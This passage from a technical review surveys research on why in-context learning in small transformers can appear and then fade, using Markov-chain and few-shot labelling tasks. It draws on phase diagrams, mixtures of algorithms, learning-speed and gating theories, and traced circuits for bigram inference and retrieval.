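According to *Learning Source Structure* (2026), a 2024 study of random Markov chains had already found the early part of this sequence, in which networks move from uniform guesses to unigram and then bigram predictions. Retrieval is new, and it is possible because the training chains come from a fixed set.

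Bigram inference is transient roughly between 32 and 1,024 chains. With fewer chains it never dominates, and with 2,048 chains bigram retrieval had not noticeably appeared by the end of training. The "diversity threshold", the number of tasks above which a network generalises to new ones, therefore depends on how long the network is trained. After 839 steps, performance on new chains improved abruptly at 64 chains, and above that number it was nearly as good as on training chains. With more training, retrieval takes over at some of those higher values too, and the threshold rises. A run of fixed length can't show whether 2,048 chains are enough for bigram inference to be the asymptotic strategy.

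### A weighted mixture of algorithms

A phase diagram assigns one algorithm to each checkpoint, but a network may be between two of them. Park and colleagues therefore fitted the network's predictions with a weighted mixture of all four, a method they call linear interpolation of algorithms. At each checkpoint they looked for the weights that minimise the average squared error

$$\mathbb E_x\left[\Big(p_{\text{model}}(x)-\sum_{a}w_a\,p_a(x)\Big)^2\right]$$

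where $a$ runs over the four algorithms, no weight is negative, and the weights add up to one. The same weights have to work for every context. That requirement matters, because a single context can't determine them. After AAAABBBB, a prediction of 0.8 could come from bigram inference alone, or from a mixture of one quarter unigram inference and three quarters bigram retrieval. After ABBAABAB the two possibilities give about 0.4 and 0.28, so the two contexts together tell them apart.

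For $K=64$, unigram inference has the largest weight at first. Around step 600, the error on both training chains and new chains drops sharply as bigram inference replaces unigram inference. From about step 1,000, and for most of the remaining run, weight shifts from bigram inference to bigram retrieval. The error on training chains falls throughout. $K=64$ is the clearest example of transience, but it is also a borderline case, because bigram inference never dominates as fully as it does with more chains.

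The remaining error of the fit is around 0.001 in most settings and about 0.005 near the borders between phases. Park and colleagues call the fit almost perfect because these errors are small relative to probabilities, which are of order one. A stricter test is to compare the error with the difference between the algorithms. By a rough calculation, the squared distance between bigram inference and a correctly retrieved row is only about 0.02 after 400 states. By this standard, the fit is very good within the phases but only fair at the borders, which matter for explaining how one algorithm replaces another.

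Two controls make it unlikely that the fitting method produced the phases. When Park and colleagues fitted four arbitrary predictors, such as one that always expects state 0, the weights stayed nearly constant throughout training and no phases appeared. When they fitted the arbitrary predictors together with the four algorithms, the arbitrary predictors received almost no weight. They also tried two other forms of retrieval, which predict from a stored chain's stationary distribution, but dropped them because they contributed little.

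### Predicting the rise and fall on new chains

Park and colleagues fit the weights using only the training chains. They then used the same weights to combine the four algorithms' predictions on new chains and compared the result with the network's performance on those chains. At $K=64$, the mixture predicted both the sudden improvement when bigram inference appeared and the slow decline as bigram retrieval replaced it.

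The two-state example shows how a change that barely affects predictions on training chains can greatly affect them on new ones. In a long context from the stored 0.9 chain, bigram inference and bigram retrieval both predict about 0.9, so shifting weight between them changes little. In a long context from the new 0.6 chain, inference predicts 0.6 and retrieval predicts 0.9. An even mixture predicts 0.75, with a KL divergence of about 0.05, while pure retrieval has a KL divergence of 0.23. A shift toward retrieval can therefore slightly improve predictions on training chains while making predictions on new chains much worse, and the training loss measures only the improvement.

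This is better evidence for the decomposition than the fit itself. The algorithms make nearly the same predictions on training chains, so the weights depend on small differences between them, and a wrong decomposition could easily have matched those chains but failed on new ones.

In another run, with 128 chains and learned position vectors, the error on training chains barely changed when bigram inference appeared, but the error on new chains changed strongly. The mixture also predicted this. Unigram retrieval led for a long time in this run before either bigram algorithm became important, so the order seen at $K=64$ does not always hold.

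A more drastic test used the repeating pattern 0, 1, 2, which a random chain would almost never produce. In the unigram inference phase, the network predicted the same distribution regardless of the last state. In the bigram inference phase, it continued the pattern with 100 percent accuracy. In the bigram retrieval phase, it followed the stored chain with the most similar transitions, and accuracy fell to one third.

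The network always did slightly better on new chains than the mixture predicted. Park and colleagues suggest that bigram retrieval may develop on top of bigram inference, with some mechanism that switches it on more readily for familiar chains. If so, the mixture weights depend on the input, and using a single set for each checkpoint is only an approximation. The effect of context length also suggests this. In some networks trained on 32 chains, bigram retrieval prevails in short contexts and unigram inference in long ones, so performance on new chains gets worse as the context grows and then recovers.

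### What moves the borders

If the phases result from competition between algorithms, changing how quickly the network can learn one of them should shift the boundaries between phases. Park and colleagues changed the network and the data in several ways.

| Change from the standard setup | Effect on the phases |
|---|---|
| Stream four times as wide | Bigram inference needs 1,024 chains to appear instead of 64 |
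| Two states instead of ten | Bigram inference almost never appears, even with 2,048 chains |
| Tokens that include the last transition | Unigram retrieval disappears |
| Learned position vectors instead of rotary ones | Unigram retrieval gains ground, and bigram inference needs 256 chains |
| Feedforward layers one sixteenth as wide | Bigram inference appears with only 32 chains |
| Feedforward layers four times as wide | Bigram inference never appears with 64 chains |
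| One attention head, or 16, per layer | Little change |

The feedforward results make sense if those layers store the chains, since less storage would slow retrieval and give inference a chance to develop, while more storage would remove that chance. The wider stream probably has a similar effect to more storage. A network with a 256-dimensional stream should easily represent bigram inference, so Park and colleagues conclude that it learns retrieval sooner and that bigram inference develops too late to take the lead.

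The result for width also depends on what the comparison holds constant. When all networks were trained for 10,000 steps, wider ones seemed better at handling new chains, as Kirsch and colleagues had reported earlier. When all networks were given the same amount of computation, which means fewer steps for wider ones, this advantage vanished and smaller networks developed bigram inference more reliably. This seems to conflict with the 2023 Omniglot experiments, in which extra width helped ICL. But a wider network also has more weights to memorise with, and whether extra width favours ICL or memorisation may well differ between tasks.

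Park and colleagues attribute the near absence of bigram inference to two-state chains being easier to store. With 2,048 stored chains and only two numbers to describe each, almost any new chain also has a close neighbour in the training set. Retrieval therefore generalises well, and its predictions are hard to distinguish from those of inference. The border in that experiment may partly reflect this similarity between the two algorithms' predictions.

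The experiment with transition tokens isolates a different factor. Normally a network needs attention to combine two neighbouring states before it can count transitions. Here each token already encoded the current state and the transition that led to it, so the network could count transitions as easily as states. Unigram retrieval had appeared because it was simpler than bigram retrieval, and it vanished once it lost that advantage. Park and colleagues changed only how the task was presented, so a temporary strategy can exist because of a difficulty that a better input format removes.

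Learned position vectors had the opposite effect in the two-layer Omniglot network, where ICL emerged only with them. Such details evidently affect which circuits form easily, and neither finding transfers to the other task.

### What a mixture of outputs leaves open

All the evidence so far concerns what the network predicts. A mixture of four formulas can describe those predictions accurately even if the network does not contain four circuits. A single circuit that changed gradually could produce the same series of outputs. For example, retrieval and inference are both forms of Bayesian averaging. Retrieval averages over $K$ stored chains and inference over all possible chains, so a network could move from one to the other by gradually changing which chains it averages over.

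The weights are also a poor guide to how the algorithms interact. They must add up to one, so an increase in one algorithm's weight always lowers the combined weight of the others. Crossing curves therefore don't show that the algorithms compete, since the curves would cross in the same way if bigram retrieval grew while the bigram inference circuit stayed intact but lost influence over the output. Park and colleagues raise this possibility and leave it open.

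Models that behave the same way can use different mechanisms in practice. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) tested the language model GPT-2 small and five models with the same architecture that differed from each other only in their random seeds. All six were good at working out which of two people a sentence refers to. Transferring the answer from one input to another required copying the outputs of three attention heads in GPT-2 small, but only two in each of the other models. In one language model, the number of heads required rose from two to three and then returned to two during the second half of training.

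Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, raise a different objection to comparing predictions. They call the comparison fragile because different sets of probabilities over the possible chains can lead to the same prediction for the next state. They instead sample many continuations of a prompt from a trained network and estimate a transition matrix from each. The spread of these matrices shows which chains are plausible according to the network's outputs. In a close replication of the Markov task, they again found both the effect of diversity and the transience, which was clearest at 8 chains. Their prompts were only eight states long and their training sequences were twice as long as Park and colleagues', so the values of $K$ are not directly comparable. They also could not verify that trained transformers meet the method's mathematical conditions.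 Still, the agreement makes it less likely that transience in this task is an artefact of comparing next-state predictions. The method uses only the network's outputs, so it cannot identify which components produce the transience.

### Evidence from neurons and attention

Park and colleagues looked for stored chains in the feedforward block of the second layer. They converted each neuron's output weights into a distribution over next states. For each of 100 randomly chosen rows from the training chains' transition matrices, they found the neuron with the closest distribution, then averaged the KL divergences. They did the same for rows from chains outside the training set. For an untrained network, the average divergence was 0.34.

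| $K$ | Closest neuron to rows from training chains | Closest neuron to rows from new chains |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 64 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 2,048 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

With 4 chains, the neurons clearly hold the training rows. With 64 chains, the case that matters most for transience, the difference is only 0.02, which is weak support for Park and colleagues' statement that they can reconstruct matrices from neurons in the retrieval phase. But the test may be too strict. Sixty-four chains have 640 rows and the layer has 256 neurons, so the rows can't each have their own neuron. Consistent with this, reconstructing a row took combinations of more neurons as $K$ grew. The weak result for single neurons is therefore compatible with retrieval but does little to confirm it.

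The attention maps are more informative. Park and colleagues trained a network with one head per layer on 64 chains and examined it at three points.

| Step | Leading algorithm | Layer 1 attends to | Layer 2 attends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 189 | Unigram inference | Most of the context | Most of the context |
| 855 | Bigram inference | The previous state | States that followed earlier occurrences of the current one |
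| 110,133 | Bigram retrieval | The previous state and partly the current one | Nearly all positions evenly |

The pattern at step 855 is an induction circuit. The later pattern suggests that layer 1 encodes each transition and layer 2 then pools them all, which would suit a network that must select the best-fitting stored chain.

In the Omniglot network, ICL and CIWL share the matching and copying in layer 2 and conflict in layer 1. The Markov network's attention maps suggest the opposite arrangement. Both bigram algorithms need the previous state, so layer 1 keeps doing most of the same work after the switch, while layer 2 changes from selective matching to broad pooling. If this is right, which layer two strategies share depends on what their calculations have in common. However, this inference rests on attention patterns from one small network, and nobody in this study swapped layers between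 checkpoints as Singh and colleagues did.

Near the borders between phases, the attention maps correlated highly with the average of the maps from the two neighbouring phases. Park and colleagues take this as support for two algorithms operating at once. But a head that was gradually changing from one pattern to the other would also resemble an average of the two halfway through, and the network with one head per layer has no second head to hold the other algorithm. They suggest that a single head might serve several algorithms by using different directions in the residual stream. Using 16 heads instead of one had little effect, which fits this suggestion and makes competition for whole heads an unlikely cause of the transience.

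Park and colleagues describe the maps as consistent with their algorithms and say that interventions could help confirm them. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) later carried out such interventions in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* and traced a separate circuit for each of the four phases.

The original study gives conflicting hints about whether the algorithms interact. Bigram inference fails to appear whenever retrieval is easy to learn, as expected if learning retrieval early leaves too little error for inference to learn from. But when bigram inference does appear, it appears at almost the same step for very different values of $K$, which suggests that the progress of retrieval hardly affects it. Park and colleagues propose blocking bigram retrieval and checking whether bigram inference then emerges with fewer than 64 chains. This experiment would help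 most, but they did not yet know how to block one algorithm without disturbing the other.

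## Learning speed, gating and capacity as causes of the switch

Park and colleagues' phase diagrams suggest that a network's algorithm depends partly on which circuit it learns faster, but they don't show what sets the speeds. One possibility, simpler than coopetition, is that the two circuits share no parts and affect each other only because both learn from the same error, so when one reduces the error, the other has less to learn from. Nguyen and Reddy (2024) worked this out mathematically for a very small network in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*.

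### Circuits that share only the error

Nguyen and Reddy simplified the few-shot labelling task. Before training, they drew $K$ random vectors of 63 numbers, called items, and randomly gave each a fixed label of +1 or −1. Here $K$, the data diversity, is the number of items. Each training sequence contains 100 labelled items, then a copy of one of them (the target) without its label, so ICL and IWL can each predict the missing label. The ICL test uses new items, and the IWL test leaves the target out of the context.

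The network has one attention layer followed by a feedforward block. It doesn't need a previous-token head, because each token contains an item and its label. The network memorised the labels and never acquired in-context learning (ICL) when there were far fewer than 10,000 items, and it acquired ICL but showed no in-weights learning (IWL) when there were far more. Near 10,000, which of the two it learned depended on the random seed, and few runs ended in between.

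To explain this, Nguyen and Reddy assume that the attention head does all the copying, the feedforward block does all the memorising, and the network adds their scores. The head's score for a target $x$ is

$$z_{\text{ATT}}=w\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{e^{\beta\,x_j\cdot x}}{\sum_k e^{\beta\,x_k\cdot x}}\;\ell_j$$

where $\ell_j$ is the label of context item $x_j$ and $N$ is the number of items in the context. The number $\beta$ sets how sharply the head picks out the match, and $w$ sets how strongly the copied label counts. With 100 items, the match receives 1 percent of the attention at $\beta=0$, about 60 percent at $\beta=5$ and over 99 percent at $\beta=10$.

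Early in training, gradient descent changes these two numbers at the rates

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=\frac{c_1}{N}\left(e^{\beta}-c_2w\right),\qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt}=\frac{c_1}{N}\,w\,e^{\beta}$$

Both rates are small at first because of the factor $1/N$. As $w$ and $\beta$ grow, $e^\beta$ speeds up their growth, so ICL appears suddenly after a long plateau.

The feedforward block affects ICL only through $c_1$ and $c_2$, and $c_1$, the average probability that the block assigns to the wrong label, matters more. This probability starts at about 0.5, and if the block memorises the labels well enough to lower it to 0.01, ICL develops fifty times more slowly. If memorisation becomes nearly perfect before ICL has formed, ICL never forms. Until ICL forms, it has no comparable effect on memorisation.

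### A scaling law for memorisation

Whether ICL forms therefore depends on two times. Without any memorisation, the head needs a time of about $N\sqrt{2\pi}\,e^{-\beta_0}$, where $\beta_0$ is the initial value of $\beta$. The time that memorisation leaves available is

$$I_K=2\int_0^\infty c_1(t)\,dt$$

Nguyen and Reddy had no theory for $I_K$, so they measured it by training feedforward blocks in isolation on 500 to 50,000 items. It grew roughly as $K^{0.7}$, so with ten times as many items, ICL has about five times as long to form. $I_K$ was also finite throughout this range, so the blocks did not run out of capacity. ICL prevails above 10,000 items because the network takes too long to memorise them, although it eventually could.

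Since the head's time is proportional to $N$, setting the two times equal implies that the threshold should grow as $N^{1/0.7}$, or about $N^{1.43}$. The measured exponent in the full network was 1.41. This is good evidence for the independence assumption, because the 0.7 came from blocks trained without an attention head.

The theory also explains why the random seed matters near the threshold. The time the head takes to learn depends exponentially on $\beta_0$, so small differences in the initial weights can decide whether it finishes in time. In about 250 runs near the threshold, ICL appeared either fairly early or not at all.

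The theory also predicts that an imbalance in the context labels helps the head leave the plateau. The target is one of the context items, so if 55 of the 100 labels are +1, its label is +1 with probability 0.55. Copying the average label therefore helps a little even before the head can find the match, and this makes $w$ positive. When Nguyen and Reddy gave every context exactly 50 labels of each kind, which removed the imbalance, far fewer runs acquired ICL. A small statistical regularity in the data can thus help ICL start, with no contribution from the rival strategy.

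### Why slow memorisation can make ICL fade

Once ICL has formed, the network's loss is approximately

$$L\approx c_3\,e^{-w}+\frac{\lambda}{2}w^2$$

$c_3$ measures how much the feedforward block still has to memorise. It starts at about 1 and falls towards zero. The second term is a weight penalty of strength $\lambda$, which pulls $w$ towards zero. The factor $e^{-w}$ also multiplies the gradient that drives memorisation. At $w=5$ this factor is about 0.007, so ICL slows memorisation greatly but doesn't stop it.

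Setting the gradient for $w$ to zero gives $we^w=c_3/\lambda$. The table shows the results for $\lambda=0.001$, the strength used in Nguyen and Reddy's simplified model.

| Remaining $c_3$ | $w$ settles at | Probability the head alone gives the right label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.25 | 0.995 |
| 0.1 | 3.39 | 0.97 |
| 0.01 | 1.75 | 0.85 |
| 0.001 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

As the block memorises more, the copied label becomes less useful, and its benefit no longer outweighs the penalty on a large $w$. The head's influence therefore shrinks, so ICL fades even on new items, where the memorised labels don't help.

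In this model, ICL can rise and fall without sharing any components with IWL, but without the penalty, $w$ keeps growing and ICL stays. Nguyen and Reddy likewise found that ICL was transient in the full network only when they penalised the attention weights more heavily than the feedforward weights. This seems to conflict with the 2023 Omniglot experiments, in which a weight penalty appeared to preserve ICL. But those experiments penalised the whole network, and Nguyen and Reddy point out that such a penalty may slow memorising as well as copying, which makes its overall effect hard to predict.

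Their task also gives ICL an unusual advantage, because the context always contains an exact copy of the target. In the coopetition experiments, ICL stopped fading when Singh and colleagues replaced the matching drawing with an exact copy of the query. Both results indicate that ICL is unlikely to fade when it can match perfectly, unless a penalty disfavors it.

A further test supports independence. If the context contains no match, a head that has learned ICL still confidently copies some label, and is wrong half the time. The loss on the IWL test should therefore be about $-\tfrac12\log L_{\text{ICL}}$ just after ICL forms, where $L_{\text{ICL}}$ is the loss on the ICL test. An ICL loss of 0.01 would imply an IWL loss of about 2.3. Transient runs of the full network closely matched this prediction. However, this evidence comes from the network's outputs, and in the full network the head's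 output passes through the same feedforward block that does the memorising.

### Choosing the more accurate predictor

A weight penalty is not the only thing that could turn a network away from ICL. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, instead explain the switch by accuracy. (They are a different group from the Chan and colleagues who ran the 2022 Omniglot experiments.) Their model combines a memorising predictor $g$, which uses only the query, with a copying predictor $h$, which uses only the labels in the context:

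$$f(\tilde x)=\alpha(\tilde x)\,g(x)+\left(1-\alpha(\tilde x)\right)h(\tilde x)$$

Each input $\tilde x$ consists of a query $x$ and its context. The gate $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 that can differ from input to input. Ideally, the gate is 1 for inputs where $g$ has the lower expected error on new data and 0 elsewhere.

The two errors behave differently as training continues. With $C$ possible labels, and $n$ past examples of an item, the best memorising predictor has an avoidable loss of about

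$$\frac{C-1}{2}\cdot\frac{\log n}{n}$$

which shrinks towards zero. The copying predictor has a minimum error that more data can't remove, because its softmax always gives some weight to irrelevant labels.

Suppose there are ten possible labels and eight in the context, three of them relevant. With the settings that Chan and colleagues use to plot their bounds, the copying predictor's loss can't fall below about 0.19. The formula for memorising gives a loss of 0.35 after 50 examples of an item, 0.21 after 100 and 0.03 after 1,000. Copying can therefore be better at first, but memorising overtakes it soon after 100 examples, or sooner if the copying is not ideal. The 0.19 minimum depends on the model's limit on how sharply the copying predictor can compare items. Without such a limit, the minimum could be much lower and memorising might take far longer to overtake copying.

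Rare items reach this point later than common ones, so ICL and IWL can coexist for a long time on different inputs. This helps explain why long-tailed data favour ICL. It also means ICL may fade gradually, one item at a time, even if average accuracy makes it look like a single switch.

Training reveals errors on future data only indirectly, by testing the current predictors on each fresh sequence before the network learns from it. Chan and colleagues prove that a gate trained this way can do nearly as well on average as the best fixed choice, if the learning methods for the gate and the memorising predictor each have the same property.

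The theory has two gaps. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't settle what happens when ICL and IWL can perform equally well, and in their own experiments with such data ICL sometimes persisted or coexisted with IWL. The ideal gate is also too flexible to explain the loss of ICL on new items. It should keep using the context for any item the network has never encountered, since training gave $g$ no information about it, but in Nguyen and Reddy's transient runs, accuracy on such items fell to chance. Trained networks must therefore have a coarser gate than the ideal one, or lose part of the copying circuit.

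### Circuits for bigram inference and bigram retrieval

Both theories treat the circuits as given. Gibson and colleagues traced the circuits for the Markov task in a two-layer transformer with one attention head and one feedforward block per layer. They replaced the information passing along one connection at a time with its average over many sequences and measured how much the predictions changed. They then kept only the important connections and checked whether the reduced network still worked.

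For bigram inference, they found the usual induction head plus the first feedforward block, which an induction head doesn't strictly need. This block processes each pair of neighbouring states before the layer-2 head searches for matches. The second feedforward block turns the result into a prediction.

The circuit for bigram retrieval works differently:

1. Encode: the layer-1 head attends to the previous state, and the first feedforward block turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector $\lambda(s_{i-1},s_i)$.
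2. Pool: the layer-2 head averages these vectors over the whole context, which gives a "task vector" $\varphi_n=\frac1n\sum_i\lambda(s_{i-1},s_i)$.
3. Decode: the second feedforward block combines the task vector with the current state $s_n$ and produces the matching row of a stored transition matrix.

The encoding has to be nonlinear. A linear code would add a vector for the first state of each pair to a vector for the second, so the average would depend only on how often each state comes first or second. The sequences AAAABBBB and ABBAABAB would have identical averages, although the first switches state once and the second five times. Attention alone can't provide the nonlinear step, so retrieval needs the first feedforward block.

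To test whether the task vector identifies the chain, Gibson and colleagues took it from a sequence produced by one chain and inserted it while the network processed a sequence from another. The network then used the first chain to predict what follows the current state of the second sequence. Simple decoders also recovered the chain's identity from the vector much better than they recovered its transition frequencies. These results are much stronger evidence than attention maps, and confirm that the network has a retrieval mechanism that selects a stored chain.

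The evidence is less clear where transience begins. Gibson and colleagues traced the clearest retrieval circuit in a network trained on 32 chains. With 64 and 128 chains, the reduced circuit no longer reproduced the network's behaviour well, and they had to restore many more connections. Swapping task vectors still worked, so the basic mechanism was probably the same, but the tracing doesn't rule out that some of the extra connections were left over from, or shared with, bigram inference.

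### How an early lead can last

Gibson and colleagues explain the competition between circuits with a gate that is simpler than the one in Chan and colleagues' theory. Let $\pi_a$ and $\pi_b$ be the probabilities that two circuits give to the correct next state. The network's probability is

$$\pi=\theta\,\pi_a+(1-\theta)\,\pi_b$$

where the gate $\theta$ lies between 0 and 1. The loss is $-\log\pi$, so gradient descent changes $\theta$ in proportion to

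$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta}=\frac{\pi_a-\pi_b}{\pi}$$

The circuit that currently predicts better gains weight. If the circuits have separate parameters, $u_a$ and $u_b$, these receive the updates

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_a}=\frac{\theta}{\pi}\frac{\partial\pi_a}{\partial u_a},\qquad -\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_b}=\frac{1-\theta}{\pi}\frac{\partial\pi_b}{\partial u_b}$$

so the circuit that loses weight also learns more slowly.

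Suppose circuit a gives the correct state a probability of 0.3 and circuit b gives it 0.2. The last two columns show the factors that multiply each circuit's gradient.

| $\theta$ | Network's probability | Factor for circuit a | Factor for circuit b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.27 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.29 | 3.1 | 0.34 |
| 0.99 | 0.299 | 3.3 | 0.033 |

If learning speed is proportional to the gradient, an improvement that would take circuit b 1,000 steps at an even gate takes about 60,000 steps at $\theta=0.99$. Once circuit a has improved to 0.6, the same improvement in b takes about 120,000 steps. If b had started with 0.3 and a with 0.2, a would be the slow learner instead. A small early difference can therefore decide which circuit the network uses for the rest of a run, even if the other would be better after full training.

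This lock-in may not be permanent. Circuit b still learns as long as $\theta$ is below 1, and if it overtakes a, the gate moves back. The same equation can therefore produce transience, where a fast circuit leads for a long time until a slower but better one takes over. The lead is permanent only if the leading strategy ends up at least as good as its rival, or develops into one that is.

The illustration probably exaggerates the delay. Gibson and colleagues mainly trained with AdamW, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. A circuit whose gradients have shrunk fiftyfold may therefore slow down by much less than a factor of fifty.

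### The lower threshold is a race

With sequences of 256 states, Gibson and colleagues found that bigram inference appeared only above about 94 chains. Below that threshold, unigram retrieval forms instead. The exact number depends on the setup, and Park and colleagues found bigram inference at 64 chains with sequences twice as long.

The competitor at this threshold is therefore unigram retrieval, which takes longer to learn as the number of chains grows, while the induction head takes about as long as before. Near the threshold the outcome is all or nothing, as in Nguyen and Reddy's network. Among 64 runs that used 94 chains and differed only in their seeds, some developed bigram inference early and the others still lacked it after 50,000 steps.

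More chains also make unigram retrieval less accurate, since more of them have similar stationary distributions. The threshold might therefore reflect accuracy instead of learning speed, and comparing values of $K$ can't separate the two. Gibson and colleagues tested learning speed directly with two interventions.

In the first experiment, they reduced the gradient on previous-state attention in layer 1 to a tenth, without changing what the network computes. This slows the induction head but not unigram retrieval, which attends broadly to the context. The threshold roughly doubled, even though they trained ten times as long to allow for the slower learning. Because neither the architecture nor the best achievable loss had changed, this is strong evidence that learning speed helps to set the threshold.

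In the second, they added a learned vector identifying the chain that had produced each sequence to the input of the second feedforward block. This speeds up memorisation, and the threshold rose about tenfold. The result is harder to interpret because the extra information also makes memorisation more accurate. An ordinary network has to infer the chain from the context, which it can't do reliably after only a few states. The tenfold rise may therefore reflect gains in both speed and accuracy.

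When unigram retrieval becomes dominant first, inference does not take over later, because unigram retrieval develops into bigram retrieval, which has a lower training loss than bigram inference.

### The upper threshold is a limit on capacity

Above the lower threshold, bigram inference forms first, but bigram retrieval can still reach a lower training loss. Knowing the training chains would always help a predictor with unlimited memory, but a real network has limited capacity to store them. Gibson and colleagues propose that above a second threshold, near 7,000 chains, the network can no longer store them well enough for retrieval to take over, so bigram inference would be the asymptotic strategy.

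Between the two thresholds, bigram inference is transient. Gibson and colleagues measured the time from its appearance until the training loss fell below the lowest loss that bigram inference can achieve, and fitted the formula

$$\Delta\tau\propto(K_2^*-K)^{-2},\qquad K_2^*\approx7{,}000$$

with an added linear term. Leaving that term out, the phase lasts about four times as long at 3,500 chains as at very small $K$, and 100 times as long at 6,300.

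This interval ends once memorisation has begun to help, when the network may still be able to handle new chains. Gibson and colleagues estimate that, with more than about 256 chains, the network would memorise only some of them even after very long training. Retrieval can therefore take over on some chains while inference remains useful on others, which is closer to Chan and colleagues' gate for each input than to a single $\theta$ for the whole network.

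The figure of 7,000 is a long extrapolation, since the main set of networks covers only 8 to 1,024 chains. Between 128 and 1,024, the power law on its own lengthens the phase by only about a third. Most of the predicted growth lies closer to the threshold, where training long enough to observe the switch takes a very large amount of compute. A second estimate extrapolates the falling share of memorised chains linearly and reaches zero at about 5,000. It is encouraging that the two estimates roughly agree, but both depend on an assumed curve. Gibson and colleagues also note that with many chains the loss keeps falling slowly, so a longer run might still end in retrieval.

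The evidence for what limits capacity is better than the evidence for the exact number. It comes from varying the size of each part of a reduced model that contained only the encode, pool and decode steps. A second hidden layer in the encoder made almost no difference. Removing one of the decoder's two hidden layers lowered the threshold about tenfold, and the threshold also rose steeply with the size of the task vector. The difficulty therefore seems to lie mainly in producing the right transition probabilities once the network has identified the chain.

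Capacity thus matters here, unlike in Nguyen and Reddy's network, which could have memorised every dataset they tried. How much the network can store determines whether data diversity prevents memorisation or only delays it. The two can look the same in a short training run.

A single kind of circuit can carry out both algorithms. In the reduced model, encoding, pooling and decoding also performed bigram inference, without an induction head, when the task vector was large enough to hold a full transition matrix and the training data were diverse. When Gibson and colleagues forced the second attention layer of a full transformer to pool evenly, all four phases still appeared once the residual stream was wide enough. In the standard 64-dimensional network, however, the attention patterns show an induction head forming and then disappearing.

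### The reverse of the few-shot arrangement

Park and colleagues' attention maps suggested that the two bigram algorithms share layer 1 and differ in layer 2, whereas ICL and CIWL in the few-shot network share layer 2 and differ in layer 1. Gibson and colleagues' measurements and traced circuits also suggest that the bigram algorithms share layer 1, and in both circuits the first feedforward block also processes pairs of states.

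These measurements suggest that the bigram circuits share layer 1, but don't test it directly. The clearest examples of the two circuits come from different networks, one trained on 1,024 chains and the other on 32. Similar attention doesn't guarantee that layer 1 writes the information in the same form, or that a layer 2 trained for retrieval could use a layer 1 trained for inference. Layer swaps within a transient run, like those of Singh and colleagues, would test this. If layer 1 is shared, combining layer 1 from late in the run with layer 2 from earlier should still produce a network that performs bigram inference.

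Sharing parts also wouldn't show that one strategy helps the other form. Gibson and colleagues' interventions test the effect of learning speed, not whether retrieval and inference cooperate. The closest equivalent to the coopetition transplants would be to freeze layer 1 from a retrieval network and train the other layers on so many chains that only inference works. If inference then formed sooner than with an untrained layer 1, that would show that retrieval can help it form.

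Some of their results make such help seem unnecessary. As in Park and colleagues' runs, the induction head formed at about the same time for very different values of $K$. In a simplified attention-only network, it also formed when the supply of chains was unlimited and there was nothing to retrieve. This happens because random chains are slightly more likely than chance to return to the state before the current one, so attending to the previous state lowers the loss a little even before layer 2 can use it.

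When Gibson and colleagues removed this short-range correlation, previous-state attention at first grew quadratically with training time instead of linearly. The initial benefit comes through a path that belongs to the unigram stage and that the finished induction head does not use. Here an earlier strategy helps a later one, whereas in coopetition the eventual winner helps the temporary strategy.

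### Does transience need shared parts?

In Nguyen and Reddy's simplified model, ICL rises and falls even though the two circuits have no parts in common, so transience does not require shared parts. Different learning speeds are enough for one strategy to lead at first, and a lower final loss or a weight penalty can later favour the other. A rise and fall in accuracy is therefore not evidence that two circuits share parts.

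Sharing may still be important in networks where it exists. The two accounts predict different outcomes when the lasting strategy is unavailable. If the circuits are independent, the temporary strategy should form at least as early as it otherwise would, because no competing strategy is reducing the error that drives learning. But if the lasting strategy helps to build shared parts, the temporary one should form later or not at all.

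Nguyen and Reddy prevented memorisation by drawing new items and labels at every training step, and ICL formed reliably. But when Singh and colleagues reshuffled the labels in the few-shot task, ICL stalled for about 60 million sequences. Learning speed and final loss alone don't explain this delay, or why using frozen layer 2 weights from CIWL training removes it.

The difference probably lies in how hard ICL is to learn without help. In Nguyen and Reddy's task, the label is part of the same token as the item, there are only two labels, and an imbalance between them gives the head an early signal to learn from. The few-shot network has to coordinate two layers and copy any of 12,800 labels, so a partly built layer 2 could speed up learning considerably, while a second strategy can add little in the simpler task. Adding labels to Nguyen and Reddy's task and placing each label in a separate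 token would show at what point another strategy starts to help.

The accounts also differ on what removes the temporary circuit. Nguyen and Reddy's account requires a penalty on the attention weights, but Singh and colleagues list no weight penalty in their training details for the two-layer network, and ICL still faded there. A direct conflict over layer 1 explains this more easily. With a gate alone, the ICL circuit could stay intact but unused, whereas the layer swaps show that layer 1 changes in the few-shot network.

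Something similar may be true of the Markov network, even though Gibson and colleagues describe its competition with a gate between distinct circuits. Each layer has only one head. Unigram retrieval needs the layer-1 head to attend broadly, while bigram inference needs it to attend to the previous state. The two bigram algorithms have equally incompatible requirements for the layer-2 head. A head can partly meet both requirements for a time, but it can't fully meet both. The circuits therefore aren't strictly independent, although the gate equation assumes they are, and part of the apparent difference in learning speed may be a conflict over a single head. Repeating the two speed interventions on a network with several heads per layer would help to separate these effects.

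## Explanations from accuracy, complexity and cost

Another group of explanations uses how accurately each strategy predicts the training data, and how hard it is to specify or learn, to predict which strategy a network will follow after a given amount of training. Unlike the explanations so far, these make no claims about circuits, such as which parts circuits share or how fast each one learns.

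Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues give the most quantitative version of this explanation in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025). They use rational analysis, an approach from cognitive science that explains a learner's behaviour as the best response to its data given its limitations.

### Two predictors and their odds

Wurgaft and colleagues reduce the network's options to two predictors. The memorising predictor $M$ assumes that the input comes from one of the $K$ training tasks and averages their predictions, giving more weight to tasks that fit the context better. The generalising predictor $G$ averages in the same way over the whole distribution from which the experimenters drew those tasks. In the Markov experiments, $M$ corresponds to retrieval and $G$ to inference.

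After $N$ training steps, the network's prediction should be a weighted average of the two:

$$h=\sigma(\eta)\,M+(1-\sigma(\eta))\,G,\qquad \sigma(\eta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}}$$

Here $\eta$ is the logarithm of the odds in favour of $M$, as a Bayesian learner would judge them after the training so far:

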